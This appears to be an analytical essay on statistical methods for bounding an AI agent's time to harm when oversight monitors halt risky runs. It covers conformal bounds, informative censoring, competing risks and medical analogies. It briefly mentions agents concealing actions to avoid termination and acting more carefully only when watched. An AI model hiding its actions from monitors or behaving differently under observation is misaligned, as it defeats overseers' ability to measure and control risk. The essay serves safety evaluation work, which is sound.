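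That is reassuring for a medical statistician who wants the whole survival curve, but much less so for an evaluator who wants a lower bound. For the evaluator, the share of would-be harms that the monitor halts matters far more than the share of all episodes it halts. In the two-type example, the monitor halts only 16% of all episodes, which is not heavy censoring. But a 10% bound depends on the earliest tenth of the harms, and nearly all of those come from the risky type, 80% of which the monitor halts.

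### How calibration spoils a correct model

Calibration on monitored logs can raise even a correct model's bounds too far. If censoring were independent, calibration would barely change them because, as Candès and colleagues explain, the evaluator subtracts the 90% quantile of the model's scores, which for a correct model would be about zero.

When halts follow danger, the bounds can be far off. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 calibration episodes of a single kind of task. The hazard is constant, and without halts 10% of episodes would cause harm before step 40 and 41% before step 200. The correct bound at α = 0.1 is 40 steps, and the evaluator's model predicts exactly 40. She applies the weighted conformal method with a cutoff c₀ of 200. The monitor raises no false alarms. It halts nine in ten of the episodes that would cause harm, just before the harm occurs, and would never have halted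 the others.

- About 590 episodes reach step 200 without harm. Of the 410 that would not, the monitor halts 369 and misses 41.
- The evaluator discards the 369 because their halting times are below 200. She keeps 631 episodes, all with the same weight because they are all the same kind of task.
- Only 10 of the 631 caused harm before step 40, which is 1.6% where the correct model leads her to expect 10%.
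- Even by step 200 only 41 of the 631 caused harm, or 6.5%. The other 93.5% all have the score 40 − 200 = −160, so the 90% quantile of the scores is −160.
- Subtracting −160 from the prediction of 40 gives a bound of 200.

Calibration raised the miscoverage of her bound from exactly 10% to 41%, because a correct model appears far too pessimistic in the calibration step.

With the cutoff that is worst for the evaluator, this method reaches 53% at r = 0.9. This is below the 65% in the table because the method also uses the halting times of episodes that caused harm, which the Kaplan–Meier estimator ignores. Evaluators rarely have those halting times, so the lower figure offers little reassurance.

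An evaluator might start with a correct model, for example one trained on sandbox runs with no monitor. Recalibrating it on monitored logs from real use would ruin it, even though doing so would seem a sensible precaution. If she instead trains the model on monitored logs, it will be wrong from the start, and calibrating it on more such logs will make it appear correct.

Current work still relies on the assumption that fails here. In *Conformal prediction regions for multivariate and censored lifetimes*, Bladt (2026) uses the same weighted calibration to derive lower bounds for the remaining lifetimes of insured couples. The assumption is plausible for his data because observation ends on the day the insurer values its portfolio, regardless of the couple's health. He sets aside contracts that customers surrender or let lapse, because nobody observes when a customer who died would have surrendered.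 A halted episode is much more like a surrendered policy than like one still open on the valuation date.

### Why the log cannot reveal the error

An evaluator might hope to detect the problem by checking whether her model reproduces the logged numbers of halts and harms at every step. If it does, the independence assumption would seem to hold.

Tsiatis (1975), in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, warned researchers not to take a model's good fit as confirmation that competing risks are independent. He considered an animal exposed to several causes of death, each with its own potential survival time, of which a researcher sees only the shortest. Harm and halting are two such causes for an episode. Tsiatis proved that for any pattern of observed deaths, some set of mutually independent survival times produces exactly the same pattern, so a model that assumes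 independence can always fit the data perfectly.

Two agents with very different risks can produce statistically identical logs, however many episodes the evaluator collects. Imagine that the first agent has a 50-step risk of 10%, and its monitor halts nine in ten would-be harms just before they occur. The second agent has a tenth of the first's hazard at every step, which gives it a 50-step risk of 1.05%, and its monitor halts runs at random at the same overall rate as the first's. At each step, a running episode then has the same chance of causing harm and the same chance of being halted, whichever agent is running.

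This is also why the miscoverage formula isn't specific to the Kaplan–Meier estimator. Any method that uses only the observed times and event indicators, and gives the right answer for the second agent, must give the same answer for the first because the data are the same. More sophisticated methods can differ only by whatever extra caution is built into them.

In the 1,000-episode example, anywhere from 0 to 135 of the halted episodes could have ended in harm if they had continued, so the log is consistent with any 50-step risk from 1% to 14.5%. An evaluator can narrow that range only with information or assumptions from outside the log.

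Slud and Rubinstein note that covariates can reveal dependence between T and C that arises from the covariates, as when both the harm rate and the halting rate are higher for database tasks. Any dependence that remains among episodes with the same covariates still can't be detected. Slud and Rubinstein illustrate this with 167 prostate cancer patients who died of cardiovascular causes, treating the 113 deaths from heart attack as the event and the 54 from stroke or embolism as censoring. A survival curve adjusted for eight covariates never differed from the Kaplan–Meier curve by more than 0.006. This close agreement does not rule out a serious error, because the adjusted curve also assumes independence among similar patients, and Slud and Rubinstein chose these data because dependence among similar patients was plausible.

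The same obstacle affects the choice between models. Komiyama and Matsuda (2026), in *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring*, calculated the best and worst performance a survival model could have if T and C could depend on each other in any way. They scored each prediction by the squared difference between the predicted survival probability and what happened (1 for survival, 0 for the event), averaged over time. The usual weighted method ranked the models in all three of their data sets, but the observed data alone supported that ranking only for mortgage prepayments, where there was little censoring.

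Komiyama and Matsuda find that confident predictions about censored cases create the most uncertainty, so models that predict harm are likely to do worse than most on this test. If a model gives a halted episode a 98% chance of no harm, its squared error at a given later step is either 0.0004 or 0.96, and the evaluator cannot know which.

### Evidence from medicine

Measuring this error directly for AI agents would require letting dangerous runs continue. The closest substitute is evidence from medicine, where doctors also intervene when they see danger and so prevent the event that a statistician wants to predict.

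*Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* (Dyagilev and Saria, 2015) describes how treatment distorts a risk score trained on patients' outcomes. If doctors always treat a certain group of high-risk patients in time, few of them die, and the model learns to associate their symptoms with low risk. Doctors who trust the score may then stop treating such patients.

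They tested this on an invented disease called SyntheticFlu. Each patient has a temperature and a white blood cell count, both on a ten-point scale. The temperature tends to rise in half of the patients, and the cell count in the other half. A patient who reaches 10 on either scale dies. Doctors may treat a patient at levels 6 to 9, which returns the patient to a mild state. They trained a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, on 1,000 simulated patients to predict death within 10 time steps. They then measured its accuracy on another 1,000 by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model ranks a patient who dies above one who doesn't, or 0.5 for random guessing.

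| Treatment in the training data | Treatment in the test data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.974 |
| High temperature, probability 0.1 | The same | 0.978 |
| High temperature, probability 0.1 | None | 0.963 |
| High temperature, probability 0.3 | None | 0.769 |
| High temperature, probability 0.3 | High cell count, probability 0.3 | 0.510 |

The score worked well when treatment in the test data followed the training pattern, but it became useless when doctors treated a different group. Agent evaluations have a similar problem. An evaluator usually wants a bound on the time to harm to decide whether an agent can run with less supervision, but reducing supervision changes the pattern of halts that made the log look safe.

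The experiment is still only indirect evidence about conformal bounds. The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, not whether a predicted time is too long. The logistic regression also counted treated patients who survived as survivors, while a survival analysis would have counted them as censored. An evaluator who made the same mistake would treat the 135 halted episodes as clean and estimate the risk at 10 in 1,000.

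Dyagilev and Saria also studied sepsis in 16,234 real intensive-care patients from one hospital, but they did not vary the treatment pattern there, so the evidence for the collapse in accuracy comes only from the invented disease, SyntheticFlu. As a remedy, they trained a score on judgements about which of two patient states is more severe. Its AUC was at least 0.973 in every SyntheticFlu test. Reviewers could compare agent transcripts in the same way, though an evaluator couldn't tell from a ranking by danger how many steps remain before harm.

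Waiting lists for liver transplants provide figures from real patients. Statisticians want to know how likely a patient is to die within 90 days without a transplant, but transplants are very common and go mainly to the patients most likely to die. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* covers 9,868 patients on the list of Eurotransplant, which allocates donor organs in several European countries. Of these, 4,998 eventually received a transplant and 3,013 died before they could.

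de Ferrante, van Rosmalen and colleagues (2024), in *Revising model for end-stage liver disease from calendar-time cross-sections*, analysed 13,274 Eurotransplant patients with cirrhosis. Eurotransplant ranks patients by a score called MELD, which it calculates from three blood values and which is higher for sicker patients. Within 90 days of joining the list, 12% of patients with scores of 6 to 14 had received a transplant, against 65% of those with scores of 36 to 40.

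The researchers first estimated the 90-day risk of death by censoring patients at transplant or removal from the list, assuming that censoring was uninformative given the MELD score. They counted patients who died within 90 days of removal as deaths. They then added censoring weights based on blood values reported later, which raised the estimated risk from 54% to 65% for patients with a score of 30, and from 10.3% to 12.2% for those with a score of 20. If the weighted figures are right, the unweighted ones err by as much as the miscoverage formula would predict for r of about 0.26 at a score of 30, and 0.16 at a score of 20. So even a system that transplants most of its sickest patients produces a far smaller error than a monitor with r = 0.9 would, presumably because the MELD score already captures much of the danger that doctors respond to.

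The weighted figures may well still be too low. Nobody can observe how long a transplanted patient would have lived without the transplant, and the weights correct only for what the records contain. De Ferrante and colleagues also found that the weights changed the absolute risks considerably but hardly changed how the model ranked patients. A model that correctly sorts dangerous tasks from safe ones can therefore still give an evaluator the wrong bounds.

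*Mitigating selection bias in organ allocation models* (Schnellinger, Cantu and colleagues, 2021) used weights to correct the official predictions of how long patients on the US lung waiting list would survive without a transplant. The AUC rose from 0.660 to 0.732 in the patients used to develop the model and from 0.693 to 0.750 in a later group, although the second difference could be due to chance (p = 0.083). Predicted survival also came closer to observed survival. However, the study took observed survival from Kaplan–Meier curves, which are themselves unreliable when transplants go to the sickest patients. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the correction matters, but it can't show that the corrected predictions are accurate.

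### When the error runs the other way

If oversight mainly halts safe episodes, the evaluator's bound will be too low. When Slud and Rubinstein reversed the censoring rates in their five groups, so that the groups with the lowest death rates had the most censoring, the estimates fell to 44.1%, 31.8% and 8.7% where true survival was 50%, 40% and 20%. The estimate is also too low in Tsiatis's numerical example. With the stronger of the two dependences he plotted, his formulas give 61% for true survival at age 5 and 17% for the estimate that assumes independence.

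In the two-type example, suppose the monitor instead halts safe episodes at a rate of 0.4 per step and never halts risky ones. The evaluator's bound at α = 0.1 is then about 3.4 steps instead of 6.4. She loses some useful running time, but the bound is still valid because its true miscoverage is 6%, below the allowed 10%.

For agents, this could happen when users stop a run because they already have what they wanted, provided that runs that are going well are also less likely to do harm later. It could also happen if a monitor reacts to what an agent announces. A cautious agent that writes "I am about to delete the old backups" is halted, while one that deletes them without comment continues. The bound would then be valid because the monitor missed the silent deletions. If the developer fixed the monitor to catch them, later logs would contain fewer harms, and a bound calculated from those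 logs could be anticonservative.

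## The view that a halt is an outcome in its own right

The calculations in the previous section treat the harms that a monitor prevented as missing data. A developer who intends to keep the monitor running can reply that no data are missing, because the 135 episodes it halted out of 1,000 did no harm and customers will get the same agent with the same monitor. On this view a halt is a competing event, which ends the episode and makes harm in it impossible, much as a patient who dies of a heart attack can no longer die of cancer.

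On this view, the quantity of interest is T′, the step at which harm occurs with oversight running, rather than T. T′ equals T if the harm comes no later than the halt, and infinity otherwise. Unlike T, it isn't a counterfactual. The evaluator knows T′ for every halted episode, no matter how strongly the halts were correlated with danger. T′ is unknown only when an episode reaches its step budget before any harm or halt.

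### Bouke's competing-hazards model

Bouke models an agent's run as a series of attempts, up to a budget of K. At each attempt t, a run that is still going can end in one of four ways, each with its own probability:

- authorised completion (sₜ)
- safe stopping by the agent itself (gₜ)
- scope escape, where an action has an effect outside what the operator sanctioned (eₜ)
- termination by a monitor (dₜ).

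Otherwise the run continues, even if the environment has just blocked the agent from doing something out of scope. Scope escape is not quite the same as harm, since it includes a harmless write to the wrong server but not a disastrous deletion within the agent's permissions. But the mathematics works for any defined harm, so an evaluator can use her own definition.

If hₜ is the sum of the four probabilities, the chance of an escape within K attempts is

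F(K) = Σ eₜ(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to K.

This is the cumulative incidence. Each term is the probability that the run lasts until attempt t, multiplied by the probability that it then ends in an escape. If the probabilities are the same at every attempt, the sum simplifies to

F(K) = (e/h)[1 − (1 − h)ᴷ].

Bouke gives an example with a budget of K = 10 attempts, no monitor and no safe stopping. If completion and escape each have a probability of 0.01 per attempt, about 9% of runs end in an escape. If each has a probability of 0.10, about 45% do. Escape is as likely as completion in both cases, but in the first, most runs are still going when the budget ends.

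A monitor lowers the cumulative incidence of escape even if its halts are unrelated to danger. For example, a hypothetical agent with e = 0.01, s = 0.04, no safe stopping and an unlimited budget escapes in e/h = 20% of runs. Adding a monitor that halts runs at random with d = 0.05 lowers the figure to 10%, because the runs are shorter. A low rate of harm under oversight is therefore not evidence that the monitor detects danger.

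Bouke also inverts the formula to find the largest budget that keeps the risk of escape within a tolerance ε, which is ln(1 − εh/e)/ln(1 − h), rounded down. With ε = 0.1, the invented agent can have at most 13 attempts without the monitor but any number with it, because the risk then never exceeds 10%.

### Estimating cumulative incidence from logs

The standard tool is the Aalen–Johansen estimator. For each step, the evaluator estimates the probability that an episode is still running, counting harms, halts and completions as endings. She multiplies this probability by the share of running episodes that cause harm at that step, then adds the products across all steps.

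Suppose that 1,000 episodes start, 10 cause harm at step 1 and a monitor then halts 490. Of the 500 that remain, 5 cause harm at step 2. The Aalen–Johansen estimate is 1% + 0.5 × 1% = 1.5%, which is the 15 harms divided by 1,000. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%, because it applies the 1% harm rate of the 500 remaining episodes to the 490 halted ones as well. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* explains that Kaplan–Meier gives the risk as if nothing else could happen first, while Aalen–Johansen gives the share of patients who will have the event when other events can prevent it.

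If every episode has the same budget, the evaluator can simply divide the number of harms by the number of episodes. The estimator becomes useful when budgets differ. Episodes with a 20-step budget drop out at step 20, and the estimator then uses episodes with longer budgets to represent them. This is valid only if the budgets were fixed by design, which is Bouke's condition from earlier. The monitor's halts don't have to meet this condition, because they are now treated as outcomes rather than as missing data.

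The view thus avoids the problem that Tsiatis identified, and *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* recommends cumulative incidence for that reason.

### The conformal bound with T set to infinity

T′ is fully observed up to the budget, as ordinary conformal prediction requires. If every past episode had a budget of 50 steps, the procedure is as follows.

1. For each calibration episode, record the step at which harm occurred. Record infinity if the episode ended in a completion, a safe stop or a halt.
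2. Replace every value above 51 with 51, and give the same value to episodes that ran out of budget. (Nobody knows what those would have done after step 50.)
3. Apply split conformal prediction to these values, and cut the resulting bound down to 51 if it is larger.

For a new episode under the same monitor, P(T′ ≥ L(X)) ≥ 1 − α. This follows directly from the standard theorem, but it is not a published method for agents. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which must now hold for the monitor as well as for the agent and its tasks. It does not require censoring weights, a model of the monitor or any assumption about how T and C are related.

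In the 1,000-episode example, the risk of harm within 50 steps is 10/1,000, or 1.0%. Suppose the evaluator's model predicts 51 for every episode. Then 990 calibration scores are zero and 10 are positive. At α = 0.02 she takes the 981st score, which is zero, so the bound is 51 and she can claim 50 steps without harm. At α = 0.01 she takes the 991st, and the bound falls to the step of the latest of the ten harms. The 2% claim is correct for T′, although it was wrong by a factor of five for T in the previous section.

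One minus the cumulative incidence of harm is the share of episodes without harm, whether or not the agent finished its work. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* warns that this kind of figure includes people who avoided the event only because something else happened to them first. Here 99% of episodes caused no harm, but only 85.5% avoided both harm and a halt.

When budgets differ, dropping the episodes that ran out of budget before step 50 biases the estimated harm rate. Suppose half of 1,000 episodes have a budget of 20 steps and half have 50. With the longer budget, the monitor halts 50% of episodes at step 10, another 10% cause harm at step 40, and the rest are harmless. Of the short-budget episodes, only the 250 halted ones have a known outcome at step 50. If the evaluator keeps those and the 500 long-budget ones, she finds 50 harms in 750 episodes, or 6.7% instead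 of 10%. She can correct this by giving a weight of 2 to each outcome that only the longer budget could reveal.

Yang and Zhao (2026), in *When does conformal calibration need censoring weights?*, studied this mistake in a related problem, predicting a set of possible outcomes by a fixed time. When they dropped incomplete cases, coverage was 87.2% against a target of 90% in simulations where 22% of cases were still event-free at that time. Coverage was slightly too high in simulations where 54% were event-free. Weights from a correct censoring model kept coverage close to the target. Yang and Zhao assume the remaining censoring is independent of the outcome given X, which is reasonable for a preset budget.

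Yang and Zhao's prediction sets are less suitable than a lower bound for rare harms. If harm occurs in 1% of episodes, the sets can have 90% coverage without ever including harm. They therefore also offer a version that calibrates each cause separately.

### Total and direct effects

Medical statisticians have argued for decades about whether to treat competing events as censoring. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) argues that the answer depends on the quantity of interest, which may be the risk without elimination of competing events (the cumulative incidence) or the risk under elimination of competing events. In a study of cancer deaths, a patient who dies of a heart attack provides complete data for the first, because he can no longer die of cancer. For the second, his death is a censoring event, because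 we don't know whether or when he would have died of cancer without the heart attack. In the same way, a halt censors T but not T′.

The choice matters most in comparisons. A treatment's total effect is its effect on the risk when competing events are not eliminated. It includes any effect the treatment has by causing or preventing competing events, which the direct effect excludes. Young and her co-authors imagine a drug that immediately kills every patient through heart disease, and its total effect on cancer deaths would be protective.

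They found a milder version of this in a real trial of oestrogen for prostate cancer, which gave 125 patients a high dose and 127 a placebo. Over five years, the estimated risk of dying of prostate cancer was 24% lower with oestrogen, but the risk of dying of something else was 28% higher. When they estimated the effect as if nobody could die of anything else, the reduction in prostate cancer deaths shrank to 9% by one method and 2% by another. All the confidence intervals included no effect, so the trial doesn't settle what oestrogen does.

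A developer could misjudge an agent update in the same way. Suppose a new version would cause harm in 150 of 1,000 episodes without oversight, up from 100, but the harm is so easy to detect that the monitor catches 145. Harm under oversight falls from 1.0% to 0.5%, although the agent would cause harm 50% more often without it. Young and colleagues recommend also reporting the effect on the competing event, which here would be a rise in halts.

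Their main reservation about direct effects is that these require a world without competing events such as death, which nobody can eliminate. This is much less of a problem for agents because a developer can switch a monitor off, although doing so outside a sandbox is dangerous.

### Halts as intercurrent events

Drug regulators have a joint guideline on such choices, ICH E9(R1), which the FDA published in the US as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). It concerns intercurrent events, which occur after treatment starts and affect what later measurements mean or whether they exist, such as a patient switching drugs. The end of the trial is a source of missing data, not an intercurrent event. In agent episodes, a halt corresponds to an intercurrent event and a step budget to the end of the trial.

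The guideline describes five strategies, which can be applied to halts.

| Strategy | Quantity when the event is a halt |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Time to harm whether or not a halt occurs, which requires following the run afterwards |
| Hypothetical | T, the time to harm if nobody halted the run |
| Composite | Time to harm or halt, whichever comes first |
| While on treatment | T′, harm that occurs before any halt |
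| Principal stratum | Time to harm among episodes that nobody would ever halt |

The treatment-policy strategy fails for terminal events such as death, and a permanent halt is also terminal. The principal stratum is little use for prediction because nobody can tell in advance which episodes belong to it. The composite strategy, which counts a halt as a harm, has supporters.

The FDA allows different strategies for different events, and even for different reasons behind the same event, which suits agent logs. For example, an evaluator may want to know whether she can remove human reviewers but keep the automated monitor. She could set T′ to infinity when the monitor halts a run and treat a reviewer's halt as censoring. Informative censoring is then a problem only for the reviewers' halts.

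The guideline also requires researchers to choose the quantity they want to estimate before they choose the data and method. That is a useful warning here, since the main attraction of T′ is that it is easy to estimate.

### The objection: one figure for the agent and its monitor

The 1.0% harm rate describes the agent and the monitor together. An agent that would cause harm in 10% of episodes, with a monitor that stops nine in ten of those, has the same rate as an unmonitored agent that causes harm in 1%, and most buyers would want to know which of the two they were getting.

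The figure can also become outdated even if the agent doesn't change. If a cheaper monitor catches only half of the harmful episodes, the risk rises to 5%. If the original monitor is down for one episode in ten, at random, the risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. The risk would be higher still if risky runs were more likely to make the monitor fail. Bouke points out that concealment lowers the chance of termination, so an agent that learned to hide its actions could cause more harm without becoming more inclined to attempt it.

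The old bounds remain valid if a new monitor would halt every episode at least as early as the old one, because T′ can then only increase. Lowering the alarm threshold on the same suspicion score meets this condition, as long as the agent doesn't behave differently in response. A new monitor that is better on average may not meet it, because it could miss harms that the old one caught.

van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, make the same objection to medical risk scores. They call the equivalent of T′ the "while untreated" risk, such as the risk of dying on a transplant waiting list. It is accurate for new patients only if doctors treat them as they treated the patients in the original data. It therefore can't guide the decision to treat, because acting on it changes the treatment pattern. Only the hypothetical risk, the equivalent of T, can do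 that, and estimating it requires the strong assumptions about independence and positivity discussed earlier.

In practice, people can mistake the risk of harm with halts in place for the risk without them. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, describe "treatment drop-in", where some patients in the data start treatment after the prediction but before the outcome. Doctors then read the resulting score as the risk without treatment, which it understates. A manager who sees "1.0% risk of harm" on an agent's data sheet could easily make the same mistake.

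T′ can still be a useful quantity. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, reject the claim that non-causal prediction models are futile or harmful, because a model can aim simply to predict what will happen to people with given characteristics. A developer who won't change the monitor needs this kind of prediction.

### Which decisions need which quantity

| Decision | Quantity | 50-step risk in the example |
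|---|---|---|
| Release the agent with the monitor used in testing | Harm with oversight | 1.0% |
| Estimate the cost of incidents in that deployment | Harm with oversight | 1.0% |
| Keep the agent running while the monitor is down | Harm without oversight | 10% |
| Compare the propensities of agents tested under different monitors | Harm without oversight | 10% |
| Remove human reviewers but keep the monitor | Harm with the monitor's halts only | Depends on who made each halt |

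Even the first two decisions require more than the risk per episode. If 100 agents each run one episode with an independent 1.0% risk of causing harm, the chance that at least one causes harm is 63%. Bouke cautions that independence needs its own justification, because agents may share a model, a task or an environment.

Calculating the risk without oversight from the risk under oversight, or the reverse, requires knowing how many of the halts prevented a harm. This is why, from the log alone, the risk without oversight could be anywhere from 1% to 14.5%. Conversely, an agent with a 10% risk without oversight could have almost any lower risk under oversight, depending on its monitor.

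The lower bounds on T and T′ are not interchangeable either. Because a halt can prevent harm but not hasten it, a valid lower bound on T is also valid for T′, though it may be far too cautious. The hypothetical agent in Bouke's model would be limited to 13 attempts even though its monitor makes any number acceptable. Using a lower bound on T′ for T is dangerous because the bound can be too high, and the error grows as the monitor improves.

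## The view that every halt should be counted as a harm

An evaluator who needs a bound on T but is unwilling to assume anything about why the monitor halts episodes can count every halt as a harm at the step where it occurred. This is the composite strategy in the drug regulators' guideline. The resulting bound is valid whatever the reason for the halts, but it may be too low to be useful.

### A bound on the observed time

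Suppose every past episode had a budget of 50 steps. For each one, the evaluator records the step at which a harm or a halt ended it, or 51 if neither occurred. She then applies split conformal prediction to these times as if they were all harm times. A two-line proof shows that this works.

1. She knows min(T, C) for every calibration episode, so split conformal prediction gives P(min(T, C) ≥ L(X)) ≥ 1 − α.
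2. T is never smaller than min(T, C), so P(T ≥ L(X)) is at least as large, and therefore also at least 1 − α.

The guarantee holds for any number of calibration episodes and any dependence between T and C. It doesn't require censoring weights, a positivity assumption, or halting times for the episodes that caused harm. Candès and colleagues call this the naive approach because it discards the censoring times.

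In the 1,000-episode example, 145 episodes ended in a harm or a halt. If the evaluator's model predicts 51 for every episode, she can claim 50 steps without harm at α = 0.15. At α = 0.1 that claim would still be true, but she can't make it, because the bound falls to the step of the 100th harm or halt. If the harms and halts are spread evenly over the 50 steps, the 100th comes at step 35.

### What the bound still needs

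Like any conformal bound, this one requires the past and new episodes to be exchangeable, but the monitor doesn't have to stay the same. Replacing T with an earlier observed time can only raise a calibration episode's score, and higher scores can only lower the bound. The evaluator's bound is therefore never higher than the one she would have calculated from the same episodes if nobody had halted them. The bound on T remains valid even if a developer changes monitors halfway through the record or switches the monitor off afterwards. A bound on T′, the time to harm with oversight running, could fail in either case.

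The presence of oversight must also not affect T. If an agent takes more care because it expects a monitor to be watching, some episodes are clean only for that reason, and counting halts as harms doesn't correct for them. If 50 of the 855 clean episodes were of this kind, the 50-step risk without a monitor could be as high as 19.5%.

The log must also date each harm to the step that caused it, even if the effects appear only after the halt.

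### Why a sharper bound needs outside knowledge

Suppose every halted episode would have caused harm an instant after the halt. The log would be the same, so any method would produce the same bound from it, but T would practically equal the observed time. A method that is valid whatever the dependence between T and C must be valid in this case too, so its bounds on T must also be valid bounds on min(T, C).

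Theorem 1 of Candès and colleagues extends this to an evaluator who is certain that T and C are independent given X. Suppose a method gives a valid bound on T for every joint distribution of X, C and T with that property. Then for every such distribution

P(min(T, C) ≥ L(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof turns the bound into a statistical test.

1. Calculate L from n episodes, and reject conditional independence if harm in the next episode comes before the bound. (Nobody could run this test on real logs, since it requires T, but the proof only needs it to exist.) When independence holds, the test rejects with probability at most α, because the bound is valid.
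2. Shah and Peters showed in 2020 that, with continuous covariates, such a test has no power. If it rejects with probability at most α under every conditionally independent distribution, it does so under every dependent one as well.
3. Now suppose that harm always comes exactly at min(T, C). The harm time then depends on C, but the data are unchanged, and so is the bound.
4. By step 2, harm still comes before the bound with probability at most α. Since the harm time is now min(T, C), this is the result.

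Assuming conditional independence is therefore not enough to justify a higher bound. The evaluator must also know something about how halting works, such as the probability that the monitor won't halt a given kind of task before step 50. The weighted methods described earlier rely on this knowledge, so they don't contradict the theorem. Candès and colleagues show that an exact guarantee is possible without weights if C is independent of X as well as T, but a monitor that halts database tasks more often than routine edits violates that condition.

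The theorem applies only to continuous covariates. If X records only three kinds of task, an evaluator who assumes conditional independence can estimate the probability of a halt for each kind directly from how often it is halted. This works less well if the three categories leave out things the monitor reacts to.

### How conservative the bound can be

Candès and colleagues illustrate the cost with X, T and C all independent of one another. T has an exponential distribution with rate 1, and C has one with rate b. The best possible bound on T is −log(1 − α), but the best possible bound on the observed time is

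−log(1 − α)/(1 + b).

The ratio of the correct bound to the simple one is 1 + b, which has no upper limit. For an agent with a constant 0.1% chance of harm per step, the correct bound at α = 0.1 is about 105 steps. If a monitor also halts the agent at random at nine times that rate, the simple bound is about 10 steps. The whole reduction is unnecessary because the halts are unrelated to danger.

The simple bound also did badly in their simulations. It reached the 90% target, but the bounds were close to zero. Censoring times averaged 2.5, while the median survival time was more than 7 in the two settings with a single covariate, so most observed times were censoring times. The method was again far too cautious in two tests that used the covariates of real COVID-19 patients, one with simulated censoring times and the other with simulated survival times.

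### Peterson's limits

The simple bound treats every halted episode as dangerous. The opposite extreme is to treat them all as harmless, and the truth must lie between the two. Peterson (1976), in *Bounds for a joint distribution function with fixed sub-distribution functions*, worked out these limits for survival curves with competing risks. In the notation used here they are

P(harm observed by step t) ≤ P(T ≤ t) ≤ P(harm or halt by step t).

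In the 1,000-episode example, the range for the 50-step risk is 1.0% to 14.5%. The simple conformal bound relies on the upper limit.

Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models*, note that these limits are the tightest the observed data alone can give, and that they are generally wide and uninformative. To narrow them, they assume a particular form for how the covariates relate to the risk at one chosen time, but leave the dependence between T and C unrestricted.

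For example, suppose an agent can have three levels of permissions, and each step up multiplies the odds of harm by the same factor. Peterson's limits are 1% to 1.5% at the first level, 2% to 3% at the second and 1% to 40% at the third, where the monitor halts many runs. The assumption narrows the third range to between about 2.7% and 8.7%. This large improvement comes from extending a pattern to the most dangerous setting, where the log contains the least evidence about it. Willems and colleagues warn that the choice of form matters and needs a practical justification.

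### The cost of false alarms

In every row of the table below, the monitor catches 90 of the 100 would-be harms, the true 50-step risk is 10%, and the correct bound at α = 0.1 is 51. Only the number of false alarms changes. The last column is again calculated with the harms and halts spread evenly over the 50 steps.

| False alarms | Halts | Peterson's limits | Simple bound at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
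| 10 | 100 | 1.0% to 11.0% | 46 |
| 45 | 135 | 1.0% to 14.5% | 35 |
| 300 | 390 | 1.0% to 40.0% | 13 |

The upper limit exceeds the true risk by exactly the share of episodes that the monitor halted by mistake. Catching more of the real dangers doesn't raise the limit, because those episodes would have counted as harms without the halt. This approach therefore suits a precise monitor, whereas a method that ignores informative censoring does worst when the monitor catches nearly all the real dangers.

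When halts come early, counting them as harms lowers the bound even without false alarms. In the earlier two-type example, the monitor halted only risky episodes, and the correct bound at α = 0.1 was 6.4 steps. Counting halts as harms gives about 1.4 steps, less than a quarter of the correct bound. This bound is safe, since its true miscoverage is 2.7%, below the 10% allowed.

Human interruptions can make the approach useless. Suppose every interruption ended the episode, and each turn had the same independent chance of being interrupted. Anthropic reported that new Claude Code users interrupt about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. At those rates, the bound at α = 0.1 could be no higher than three turns for new users and two for experienced ones, even if the agent never did any harm.

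Counting every halt as a harm could also reward developers for weakening oversight. Suppose a developer raises the alarm threshold, so that the monitor makes 10 false alarms instead of 45 but catches only 70 of the 100 would-be harms. The upper limit falls from 14.5% to 11.0%, even though the harm that customers experience triples from 1.0% to 3.0%. An evaluator who publishes the upper limit should therefore also publish the rate of harm under oversight next to it.

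### Counting only the suspect halts

The evaluator can count some kinds of censoring as harm and not others. Candès and colleagues count dropping out of a study as equivalent to the event, but use their weighted method for patients who were still under observation when the study ended. For agents, the evaluator would count a halt as a harm but treat reaching the step budget as ordinary censoring. This is useful when budgets vary, because otherwise an episode that reached a 10-step budget would count as a harm at step 10.

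The budget must be known for every episode and, given X, must be independent of both the time to harm and the halting time. Harm and halting can depend on each other in any way. Candès and colleagues warn that the assumption can fail when new treatments appear during a study, because patients who enroll late then differ from those who enrolled early. It would fail for the same reason if a developer extended the budget on the day it released a new version of the agent and X didn't record the version.

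### Ranking models without assumptions about halting

An evaluator may also want to know which of several models predicts harm best. Komiyama and Matsuda applied the same principle to this question by calculating ranges of prediction error. Under their test, one model counts as better than another only if its error is smaller under every possible dependence between T and C.

They compared three models on each data set. The last column gives the width of the range for a single model, on an error scale from 0 to 1.

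| Event | Cases | Censored before the horizon | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a full-time job | 3,343 | 56.3% | 0.138 to 0.150 |
| Leaving a music streaming service | 50,000 | 22.4% | 0.059 to 0.071 |
| Paying off a mortgage early | 36,115 | 0.4% | 0.0011 to 0.0014 |

Only the mortgage ranking still held without the independence assumption. For the streaming service, the usual weighted method appeared to separate all three models clearly, but none of the differences remained clear without that assumption. The weighted estimates were close to the optimistic end of the range in every data set. For the job seekers, the largest possible error was nearly twice the weighted estimate.

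More data would not have helped much. In simulations, the range for a single model was about 0.02 wide when 10% of cases were censored before the horizon and about 0.13 wide when half were, regardless of sample size. The weighted method's confidence intervals narrowed with more data, but around the wrong value. In one setting, 30% of cases were censored and early events tended to go with early censoring, as they would with a good monitor. The share of 95% intervals that contained the true error there fell from 85% with 250 cases to 65% with 1,000.

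Komiyama and Matsuda point out that failing to confirm a ranking doesn't show that it is wrong. In the streaming data, for example, censoring came from a fixed date on which the records ended, so independence was fairly plausible and the weighted ranking may be correct. Their method did not use the fact that the end date was fixed, much as an evaluator would disregard what she knew if she treated a preset step budget as a possible sign of danger.

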